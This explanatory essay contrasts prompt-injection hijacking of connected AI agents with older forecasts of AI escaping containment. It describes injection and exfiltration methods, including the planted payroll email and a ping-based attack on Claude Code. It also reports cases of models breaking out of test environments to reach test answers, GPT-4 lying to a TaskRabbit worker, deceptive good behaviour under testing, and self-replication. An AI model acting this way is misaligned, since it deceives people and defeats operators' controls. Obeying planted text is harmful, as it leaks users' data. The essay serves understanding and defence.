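# Hijacked AI models and escaping AI models: which danger of connection came true

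## Two ways a connected AI model can cause harm

An AI model connected to the outside world, for example through web access, a mailbox or a company's files, can cause harm in two ways. It may pursue its own goals and use the connection to get past limits that its operators set. Or an outsider may turn a model with no such goals against the person it works for by planting text where the model will read it. Early writing on AI risk mostly dealt with escape. In the AI-box experiments, for instance, a person playing a confined AI tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Hijacking by outsiders became a practical problem once companies gave language models documents and tools to work with, and it was named prompt injection in 2022.

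A designer's precautions depend on the threat model, which is the security term for a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. Designers who fear that a model will escape isolate it and watch the few channels left open, a practice the early literature called boxing. Hijacking is a risk even when the model is well behaved, so designers who fear it have to worry about every web page and message that a stranger can put in front of the model.

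### Whose aim, and who has control

Two questions sort most cases. Whose aim does the harmful action serve, and who controls the system when it acts?

| Term | Whose aim the action serves | Who controls the system |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | One that the operators did not give the system | No human; the system has got beyond its operators' limits |
| Hijacking | An outsider's | The outsider, through someone else's system |
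| Misuse | A user's own harmful aim | That user, who owns the system or has access to it |
| Accident | Nobody's | The user or operator, nominally, until the system errs |

A thief could steal a firm's customer list by instructing his own AI system to break into the firm's servers, which is misuse. He could also steal the same list by hiding an instruction in a document that the firm's AI system will open, which is hijacking. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the same distinction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* treats attacks on innocently deployed systems as a separate problem from criminals using AI to scale up their own cyberattacks.

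A connected AI model can cause harm by accident, without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave an AI assistant called OpenClaw access to her email. It deleted hundreds of messages against her commands, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's monitor of AI incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue suspected that her inbox was too big. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the session outgrew the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the software compressed the earlier text, a process that can lose instructions.

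Escape is harder to define, because "an aim of its own" can mean several things. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear hypothetical case, in which a cooking assistant copies its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server to avoid shutdown. Real cases are less clear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that broke out of isolated test environments and into another company's systems with no human directing them. They did so largely to find answers to the tests OpenAI had set, and partly to pursue goals they took from one another. On a strict reading, the final aim was still the operator's. But OpenAI wanted the tests solved inside the enclosure and never gave the models the aim of breaking into other people's servers, so the incident is better classed as an escape, though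 it is closer to an accident than the cooking assistant case is.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a related scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It classifies risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody in a mistake. They warn that these categories overlap and leave gaps, and they describe a mixed case in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. Hijacking and misuse both involve a malicious human and a compliant model, so telling them apart depends on who controls the model as well as on intent.

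### How an agent turns text into action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software, which lets it act in several steps using tools. Tools are functions outside the model for searching, opening a file, sending a message or running code.

The loop starts when software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model then produces either an answer or a structured request to call a tool, including details such as a file name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model only emits the call, while the host software executes it and returns the result. That result, which may be a web page or an email from a stranger,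 is added to the input, and the model produces its next step from everything so far.

Siu and colleagues write a single step as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the record of all earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ the stored memory, which includes the developer's instructions. The tilde means that the model draws its action *a*ₜ from a range of possible actions, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. A stranger's text enters through *Tr*, so an attacker needs no access to *f*. The text normally stays in *Tr* for the later steps of the task, and if the software saves it to *M*, it can remain after the task ends.

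A model's request has no effect until the surrounding software carries it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and places the security check in the software, which can refuse the request. On this view, a forbidden action that the software blocks is not a breach, and the check works the same way whether the request came from an outsider's text, an error or a misaligned goal. A single defence can therefore cover hijacking, accident and escape.

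### Why labels do not settle who may give orders

Developers use special tags to separate their instructions from the user's words, the model's own reasoning and tool results. They also train the model to rank these parts, and it should treat tool results as information, never as commands. Yet *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), locates the weakness where trusted instructions and outside data are combined in one input.

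Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put real user messages inside the tag for tool results, where a planted command would appear. Across four models, the probe gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the messages were user text and never more than 20 percent that they were tool text, so sounding like a user affected the models' internal activity more than the tag did.

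The same measure predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file while it summarised a web page. The agent leaked the file in 2 percent of attempts where the planted command registered least as user text and in 70 percent where it registered most. Simply stating that the text came from the user tended to make a command register more strongly as user text.

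Models do not always follow planted orders, though. In another of the researchers' tests, plain orders succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. They attribute the earlier resistance to memorised attack patterns rather than a reliable ability to tell who was speaking. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their findings about the models' internal workings apply to the largest systems.

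Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an attack on databases. An attacker could once type a database command into an ordinary web form and have the database run it. Programmers stopped this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database can never treat the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

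A model that ignored every instruction in outside material would be far less useful. A user who asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe wants it to obey the line about oven temperature, and a coding agent has to follow the manual of a program it has not used before. Siu and colleagues therefore count something as an attack only when the instruction came from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition is sound, but applying it means tracing which words caused an action and judging what the user wanted, and they concede that perfect tests for either may not exist. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from information would not be enough, since false data, such as a wrong account number on an invoice, can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions.

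### A planted email in an inbox

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email. The assistant can read her inbox, open files in her cloud folder and send email in her name. One message is from a stranger. It looks like a supplier's query, but near the end it contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the payroll file to an address outside the firm.

The model's input now holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, her one-line request and the text of twenty emails. If the stranger's sentence works, it is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Specialists call it indirect because the attacker puts it in material the model reads while working, rather than typing it into the assistant.

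The model may write the summary, perhaps noting an odd request from a supplier, and no harm follows. Or it may generate a call to open the payroll file. The file's contents are added to the model's input, and the next call sends them out without the stranger ever logging in. The software checks that each call is well formed and that the assistant has valid credentials, which it does because it uses the bookkeeper's. She gets her summary and may notice nothing.

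The Frontier Model Forum uses a very similar example and traces the leak to three permissions that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Without access to the cloud folder, the assistant could not reach the payroll, though the inbox is private too. Restricting the assistant to mail from known senders would block the stranger's instruction, unless the attacker had got into a known sender's account. But the payroll leaks because the assistant can send mail to any address. Without that permission, the payroll would stay inside the firm even if the model fully obeyed the stranger.

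An agent can have the power to send data out through a command that seems harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. It did not ask before running ping, a command that checks whether another machine is reachable. Planted text could make the agent include secrets in the address it looked up, which would send them out. Security specialists call sending private data out in this way exfiltration.

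### The confused deputy

Computer security called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. The term comes from Norm Hardy, an architect of operating systems. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

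He wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the customer and another from the system, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The customer hands over a capability for their own output file and the system supplies one for the statistics, but neither can hand over a capability they don't have.

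The bookkeeper's assistant is in much the same position. The stranger cannot open the payroll directly but can get the assistant to do it, and the software allows this because the assistant's credentials are valid. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation by using the user's authority to carry out instructions from outside content. They want software to check every tool call against what the user delegated, whereas many systems rely on one broad grant of permission at the start.

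The term "confused deputy" is used in different ways. Siu and colleagues reserve it for cases where a legitimate user gets an agent to fetch data the user isn't allowed to see. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and receives them because the agent can read the personnel database. This is close to Hardy's story, where the culprit was a customer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to injection itself, and the bookkeeper's case fits only this wider sense.

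The comparison with Hardy's compiler breaks down because the stranger's email changes the model's task from summarising mail to forwarding payroll. The compiler was still doing its original task when it wrote its output to the file name it received, as its code required. The remedy does not carry over cleanly either. A programmer could find the line of the compiler that wrote statistics and the line that wrote debugging output, and attach a separate authority to each. A language model has no such lines, and separating its capabilities helps little if the same model chooses which to use after reading the stranger's email. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the fault.

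Part of Hardy's lesson still applies to the software around the model. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. The bookkeeper's assistant would then lose access to the payroll folder and the ability to send mail as soon as the stranger's message entered its input. It would also be unable to file a real supplier's invoice or answer a new customer, which are chores people buy such assistants to do.

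## The forecast that AI would break out

Writers who worried about confined AI between 2002 and 2016 mostly imagined the same situation. A laboratory has built a system at least as intelligent as a person, perhaps far more so, and isolates it while the staff work out whether it is safe. The system may have goals its makers never intended, and it can talk only to the staff. It is a danger to the outside world, and the main question is how narrow a communication channel would still let it escape.

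### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who wanted to confine a dangerous AI to sealed hardware, with a single text link to its programmers. He replied that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would talk them into releasing it. They answered that they could always say no. *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002) describes the game he proposed to settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky would play the AI and a doubter would play the gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

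He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out.

Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules after the second game. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count as a win. The gatekeeper may ignore good arguments or drop out of character, but has to keep talking. The person playing the AI decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, that player can say the AI has provided one. Neither side may reveal what they said, because Yudkowsky thought people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would have resisted.

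In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message of July 2002, Yudkowsky gave the game the modest purpose of refuting people who felt safe because they could not imagine an AI persuading them. Two sincere doubters released the AI in the game, which is enough to show that a person's confidence in their own resistance is poor evidence of it.

The games support little beyond this, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two. He chose his opponents, so his five games were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Both losses came when more money was at stake, which may mean that gatekeepers with something to lose resist better, but two losses are too few to tell. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot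 tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on a real guard or only on someone playing a game.

Other people's attempts add little. A player known as Tuxedage won once as the AI, then played two more games to find out whether the win was skill or luck. Tuxedage lost both, one of them after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

The rules also favour the AI, because one gatekeeper has sole power to release it and can't consult anyone. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, which Yudkowsky suggested but did not test. One gatekeeper who had let him out said afterwards that he still favoured boxing where it made sense.

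One of Yudkowsky's rules is relevant to today's agents. The AI would not win merely by getting an "input-only" internet connection, which can request web pages, although he thought a real AI could obviously use one to escape. A page request sends text out in the address, much as the ping command did in the attack on Claude Code.

### Why a sealed system is of no use

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered raising AI inside a simulated world, watching how it behaved and releasing it only if it proved benign. He called the ideal version, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, a "leakproof singularity", and judged it "impossible, or at least pointless".

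Chalmers starts from the fact that a system nobody observes is of no use to anyone. Once people observe it, information flows out and affects them, and those same people can release it. The system can therefore escape without breaking anything, if its behaviour leads its observers to let it out. Chalmers has in mind a superintelligence, which he defines as a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He thought such a system could work out from talking to people, or just from reading what they had written, what behaviour would get it released.

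Chalmers concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". Both the desire to escape and the ability to do so are assumptions. His working hypothesis was that AI systems have something like values, though he admitted that this might be anthropomorphism. A superintelligence would not need hostile values to be dangerous, because indifference to human survival would be enough. He was more hopeful about earlier systems nearer the human level, and expected isolation to contain them at least for a while.

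Chalmers also wanted to stop information from leaking in. He advised against talking to the system or giving it facts about humanity, because it might learn how to manipulate its keepers. The developers of language models did the opposite and trained them on an enormous quantity of human writing. In discussing confinement, Chalmers never considers that a stranger might use the input to manipulate the AI.

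### Narrower channels and stronger containers

If the system's output is the weak point, one answer is to restrict that output. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered the danger that a superintelligence with flawed motives could cause harm through its answers and the people who read them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

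The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's puzzle as a computer security problem. *Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure, which included limits on the system's output. Such limits make it harder for the system to persuade people. A system that can only pick one of four answers conveys two bits of information at a time, which is too little for an argument, but a false answer can still mislead whoever acts on it. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

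Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made boxing part of a larger argument about systems that, as Brundage (2015) puts it in a review, vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom separated limiting what an AI can do from shaping its goals. He put boxing in the first category and divided it into physical and informational containment. Physical containment means locking up the hardware and giving it no network connection, perhaps inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because an AI might conceivably turn its own circuits into a transmitter. Informational containment restricts what the system can tell people. Each restriction makes the system less useful, and it might still persuade anyone who reads its output.

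Testing the system in the box may not help either. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour will get it released. Staff would then see the same reassuring record from a safe system and a dangerous one that was waiting. He therefore regarded boxing as a temporary aid during development and thought lasting safety had to come from the system's motives.

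James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy paid more attention to the software. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), their adversary is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level, whose motives its testers do not yet know. It might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous. In one example, an AI playing a Mario video game breaks out of the game. They conclude that researchers need a secure container before they can safely run tests.

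Escape through a software bug is the most modest version of the forecast and the easiest to test, because it doesn't require a superintelligence. A program can find a bug without understanding human psychology. It may also get out through a channel that its operators opened to bring in software. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Philosophy News, the models got out through a flaw in a store of software packages. Later guidelines by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) listed three threats to guard against, which were leaks, social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) and cyberattacks "from within the container".

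### A proof that containment is impossible

Some writers went further and argued that no container could work. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier statement that most researchers think confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues the point mathematically, based on the limits of computing.

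Suppose a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) could always determine whether running a program *R* on data *D* would harm people. For any harmless program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. Harm would return yes for the new program exactly when *T* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can a container that depends on it to decide what to run.

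The proof matters little in practice. As Yampolskiy notes, it shows only that no single test can correctly judge the safety of every possible program, and engineers may still be able to show that a particular one is safe. A container also doesn't have to predict harm, since unplugging a network cable stops every program from using it, harmful or not. Chalmers's point that people will want to use the system is still the stronger argument against boxing.

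### What these writers said about outsiders

The early texts on containment say little about outsiders who might attack the system. Yudkowsky mentions a night janitor with a mobile phone, but only as someone the AI might persuade. Every attack described in *The AGI Containment Problem* starts with the AI. Bostrom did worry that whoever controlled an oracle could use its answers to seize power, which would be misuse rather than hijacking.

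Yampolskiy (2015) gave the clearest warning in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, which sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system's own development). Under intentional causes after deployment, he included hackers who take over intelligent systems "to make them do their bidding". He also said someone could turn a safe AI bad by lying to it, and that hackers or campaigners for machine rights might help a confined system escape.

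He came closest to describing prompt injection when he suggested that an AI might catch a "cognitive (meme) virus", which he compared to the way some cults work on people's minds. He was warning that outsiders could corrupt a system through ideas as well as through its code. But he gave the warning a single sentence and did not explain how the corrupting material would reach the system or why the system would obey it. He also offered no defence, and thought that little could be done about deliberate harm once AI was widespread.

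Yampolskiy, who designed boxes to confine AI, thought the most important problem was systems that people design to be malevolent. He called the film plot in which machines become self-aware and turn on humanity "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI.

The other papers don't discuss attacks by outsiders because they were about whether isolation would hold. A boxed system receives material only from its keepers, so an outsider has no easy way to reach it.

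### The forecast in 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), is the best-known recent statement of this forecast. The adversary is again a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern AI will end up with aims nobody chose, because developers grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. In their illustrative story, a model called Sable gets a copy of itself out of its developer's control, then gathers money and human helpers, and humanity does not survive. They present the story as one of many possible paths, and are much more confident about the ending than about the steps.

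*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI that hardly needs to break out. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research, and one of them, Agent-4, develops aims that differ from the company's. In the darker of two endings, the company keeps using Agent-4 and it designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Officials and businesses, rather than a single gatekeeper at a terminal, gradually give the successor more authority because it is so useful and persuasive, and it eventually kills them. The scenario also includes Chinese spies who steal an earlier model's weights, which is theft rather than hijacking.

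### The separate claims

The forecast combines several claims, and some could prove right while others prove wrong. Four of them can be tested on systems at or below the human level:

1. AI systems will sometimes try to get past their operators' limits without anyone telling them to.
2. Capable systems will find and exploit flaws in the software that is supposed to contain them.
3. Some systems will behave better when they appear to be under test than they do otherwise.
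4. Developers will give AI systems broad access to the outside world before anyone has shown that the systems are safe.

The other three are conditional on AI well beyond human ability:

5. Such an AI could persuade a determined gatekeeper to release it, using text alone. (Researchers can already test the weaker claim that AI can persuade some gatekeepers.)
6. Any channel wide enough to make the system useful would also be wide enough for it to escape.
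7. Once out, the system could keep itself running and overpower any human attempt to stop it.

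## What was foreseen about attacks through a model's inputs

The containment writers assumed that a system's operators would supply everything it read. Researchers in computer security and machine learning instead studied programs, such as spam filters, that sorted material sent by strangers, and they expected some of those strangers to try to fool the programs. They did not worry that the programs might have goals of their own.

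### Adversarial examples

Spammers cannot get inside a spam filter, but they can try to evade it by changing the wording of their messages. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the study of such attacks to papers on spam from 2004 onwards. It distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained system, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the system's training data.

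Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out a method for evading classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online in 2017. They used the classifier's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input shift its score, to work out which changes would fool it. In one demonstration, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they altered an image so that the classifier called it a 7, though any person would still read it as a 3.

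Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the networks that were then transforming image recognition. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Write *f* for a network that takes a picture *x*, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one of *k* labels. The attacker picks a wrong label *l* and looks for the smallest change *r* that produces it:

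minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a substitute:

*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The first term keeps the change small, the second measures how far the network is from answering *l*, and *c* sets the balance between them. The attack uses the same kind of loss as training, but adjusts the picture instead of the network.

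Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks they had not been built for. Images designed to fool one digit-reading network fooled a smaller one about 20 percent of the time, while random noise more than four times as strong did so 5 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore develop such images on their own network, without access to the target.

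This research accurately described the attacker in a hijacking as an outsider who controls only the input to a system that has no bad intentions but has a flaw from training. The researchers did not foresee that an input could contain instructions that the system would follow. A classifier can return only one of its *k* labels, so an attacker can at worst get the wrong one. That may be serious if the label decides whether a file is safe to open, but no input could make the classifier open the file and send it to a stranger. Szegedy's attack also needs a numerical search, whereas a hijacker can write a plain request in an email, which defences against faint changes to pixels do nothing to stop.

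### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) turned these laboratory findings into a forecast. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Roman Yampolskiy, the designer of AI boxes, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. It considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It covered both misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and hijacking, in which they compromise someone else's AI system, but gave most of its space to misuse.

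"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that attacks on AI systems would become more common, because companies were going to deploy AI widely and the systems had "novel unresolved vulnerabilities", including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. For example, a self-driving car might mistake a stop sign with a few altered pixels for something else. If many robots ran identical software, the paper added, a single attack could make them all fail at once.

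One fictional scenario from 2018 comes close to an attack by planted text. Jackie manages a security robot. An AI system infers from her online profile that she likes model trains, and an advertisement then offers her a brochure containing malware that steals her password for the robot's controls. The criminals go through Jackie because reading brochures was not part of a security robot's job in 2018. By 2023, an AI office assistant might have opened the brochure for her.

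Brundage and colleagues came closest to the idea of hijacking a model through its inputs in an appendix of research questions. They asked whether developers could prove that a system's goals would stay constant when adversaries tried to change them. Changing a system's goals goes well beyond making it misread a sign. But they treated this as a problem for formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, and did not say how an adversary might do it. They also asked, with good reason as it turned out, what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

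The forecast's five-year period ended in February 2023, five months after prompt injection got its name. The forecast was right about the kind of attack and roughly right about the timing, but it did not include the mechanism. That omission is understandable, because OpenAI did not describe its method of training language models to follow written instructions until March 2022, and before such models existed there was little to attack in this way.

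### Who found prompt injection, and who named it

The first known report came two months later. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026) gives the dates. On 3 May 2022 the company, which works on AI security, emailed OpenAI about a flaw it had found while using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, then kept the matter private until 22 September. According to Wikipedia, Preamble's Jonathan Cefalu called the flaw "command injection".

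This account comes from a vendor claiming to have been first, though it reproduces the emails. It doesn't explain what OpenAI did with the warning. Private disclosure normally gives a software company time to repair a fault before criminals hear of it, and Brundage and colleagues had wondered whether the practice would suit AI. The public discovery in September concerned the same model, so four months of secrecy had not produced a lasting repair.

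Riley Goodside made that discovery. He asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then warned GPT-3 that the passage might contain tricks and told it to translate the passage regardless, but it printed the taunt again. He posted the examples on Twitter.

The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) explained why the trick was a security problem. Developers were already selling software that joined their own instructions to a customer's text and sent the result to GPT-3 as a single string, so anyone who could write part of the string could change the instructions. Willison also got GPT-3 to print the developer's half of the string, which some companies might regard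 as a trade secret.

The name "prompt injection" came from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison hoped that sending instructions and data separately, which fixed SQL injection, would also work for language models, but a reader told him that one OpenAI model already did this and was still vulnerable. Other defences failed just as quickly. Goodside tried putting the passage in quotation marks within a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way round it. Several people suggested using a second AI prompt to detect attacks, and Marco Buono responded with an attack that also told the detector to report nothing wrong. By 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. In April 2023 he added to the original post that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,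 with current language model designs.

On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet mentioning remote work. Users soon got it to repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The bot could only post tweets, so the attacks did no more than embarrass the startup.

Willison thought prompt injection resembled adversarial examples, and he linked to research on "universal adversarial triggers", strings of tokens that push a language model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text. But he and Goodside found the flaw by typing English sentences into a commercial service, without needing gradients or a copy of the model.

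Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* concedes that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because language models were cut off from outside systems. The concession is more believable because the company has commercial reasons to say otherwise. The danger would depend on what developers connected the models to.

### What OpenAI considered as it connected its models

OpenAI had begun connecting language models to the web in the laboratory before anyone reported prompt injection. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. At every step it received a new summary containing the user's question and the text of the current page, the mixture that prompt injection exploits.

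Their discussion of live web access was about what the model might do to the world. They wrote that if it could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model stumbled on it. They considered the risk very low, since the model could only send searches and follow existing links, and seemed far too weak to gain further powers. They cited the science-fiction novel *Crystal Society* for a system that does gain them, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the more serious risks from much more capable models. They proposed a higher burden of proof for giving stronger models web access, and tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

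All of these concerns are about what the model might do to the outside world. Nakano and colleagues did worry about the web pages the model read, but as sources that might be wrong. They relied on Bing's filtering and on instructions to prefer trustworthy sites, and they admitted that the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable ones. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, judges with hindsight that WebGPT was easy to hijack and had no defence. This mattered little at the time because WebGPT could not access anyone's files or send messages, so a hostile page could hardly have caused more than a false answer.

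By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, prompt injection had been public for six months, so that excuse no longer applied. The most striking pages of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the new model, describe a test of escape. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, to see whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

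In a famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human had suggested and helped with many of the steps. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but ARC tested early versions without further training for the task, and the released model was better at some of the relevant skills. Later models went further. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test that required a system to transfer its full weights to another machine and run there.

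The card also covers misuse through tools. One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and other services, and used it to find and buy a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. The same procedure might also work for a dangerous compound. But the main text never mentions prompt injection, though one example shows GPT-4 warning a programmer about SQL injection. It discusses jailbreaks, in which a user persuades the model to ignore its safety rules, and hostile system messages, which abuse the channel for a developer's standing instructions. In both cases the attacker is someone whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The main text does not discuss attacks by a stranger who writes a web page for the model to find.

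The choice of testers may explain part of the gap. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts and conceded that its selection probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The group included cybersecurity specialists, but the work described in the card examined how far GPT-4 could help someone attack other people's software and staff. The dangers considered were therefore those that the model or its user might pose to others.

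OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published later the same month, by contrast names dangers in both directions. Plugins let ChatGPT call outside services, for example to book a table or search a company's files. OpenAI warned that the model might take mistaken or misaligned actions and that criminals might gain new abilities. It also reported that its testers had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to "perform sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.

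The technical precautions mostly restricted what a model could send out. OpenAI's browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, a limit the company said would reduce some risks but not eliminate them. Its code-running plugin worked in a sandbox without internet access. These limits help against both hijacking and escape.

The weak point was the retrieval plugin, which searched a user's files, notes and emails. OpenAI's announcement assessed each plugin separately. It said this one had no external effects and that the main risk was data authorisation and privacy, which was fair for the plugin by itself. But emails can come from strangers, and the text the plugin found went into a conversation where the user might have enabled other plugins that did have external effects. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, soon used a different pair of plugins to demonstrate the danger of combining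 them. As Willison (2023) described it, a web page read through one plugin triggered another and exposed the user's private email.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, was also worried about plugins. He asked in the Financial Times (2023) what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online or get into a bank account, and warned of a world with humans "out of the loop". His question applies equally whether the model makes a mistake, pursues its own aims or follows a stranger's instructions.

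### How much warning there was

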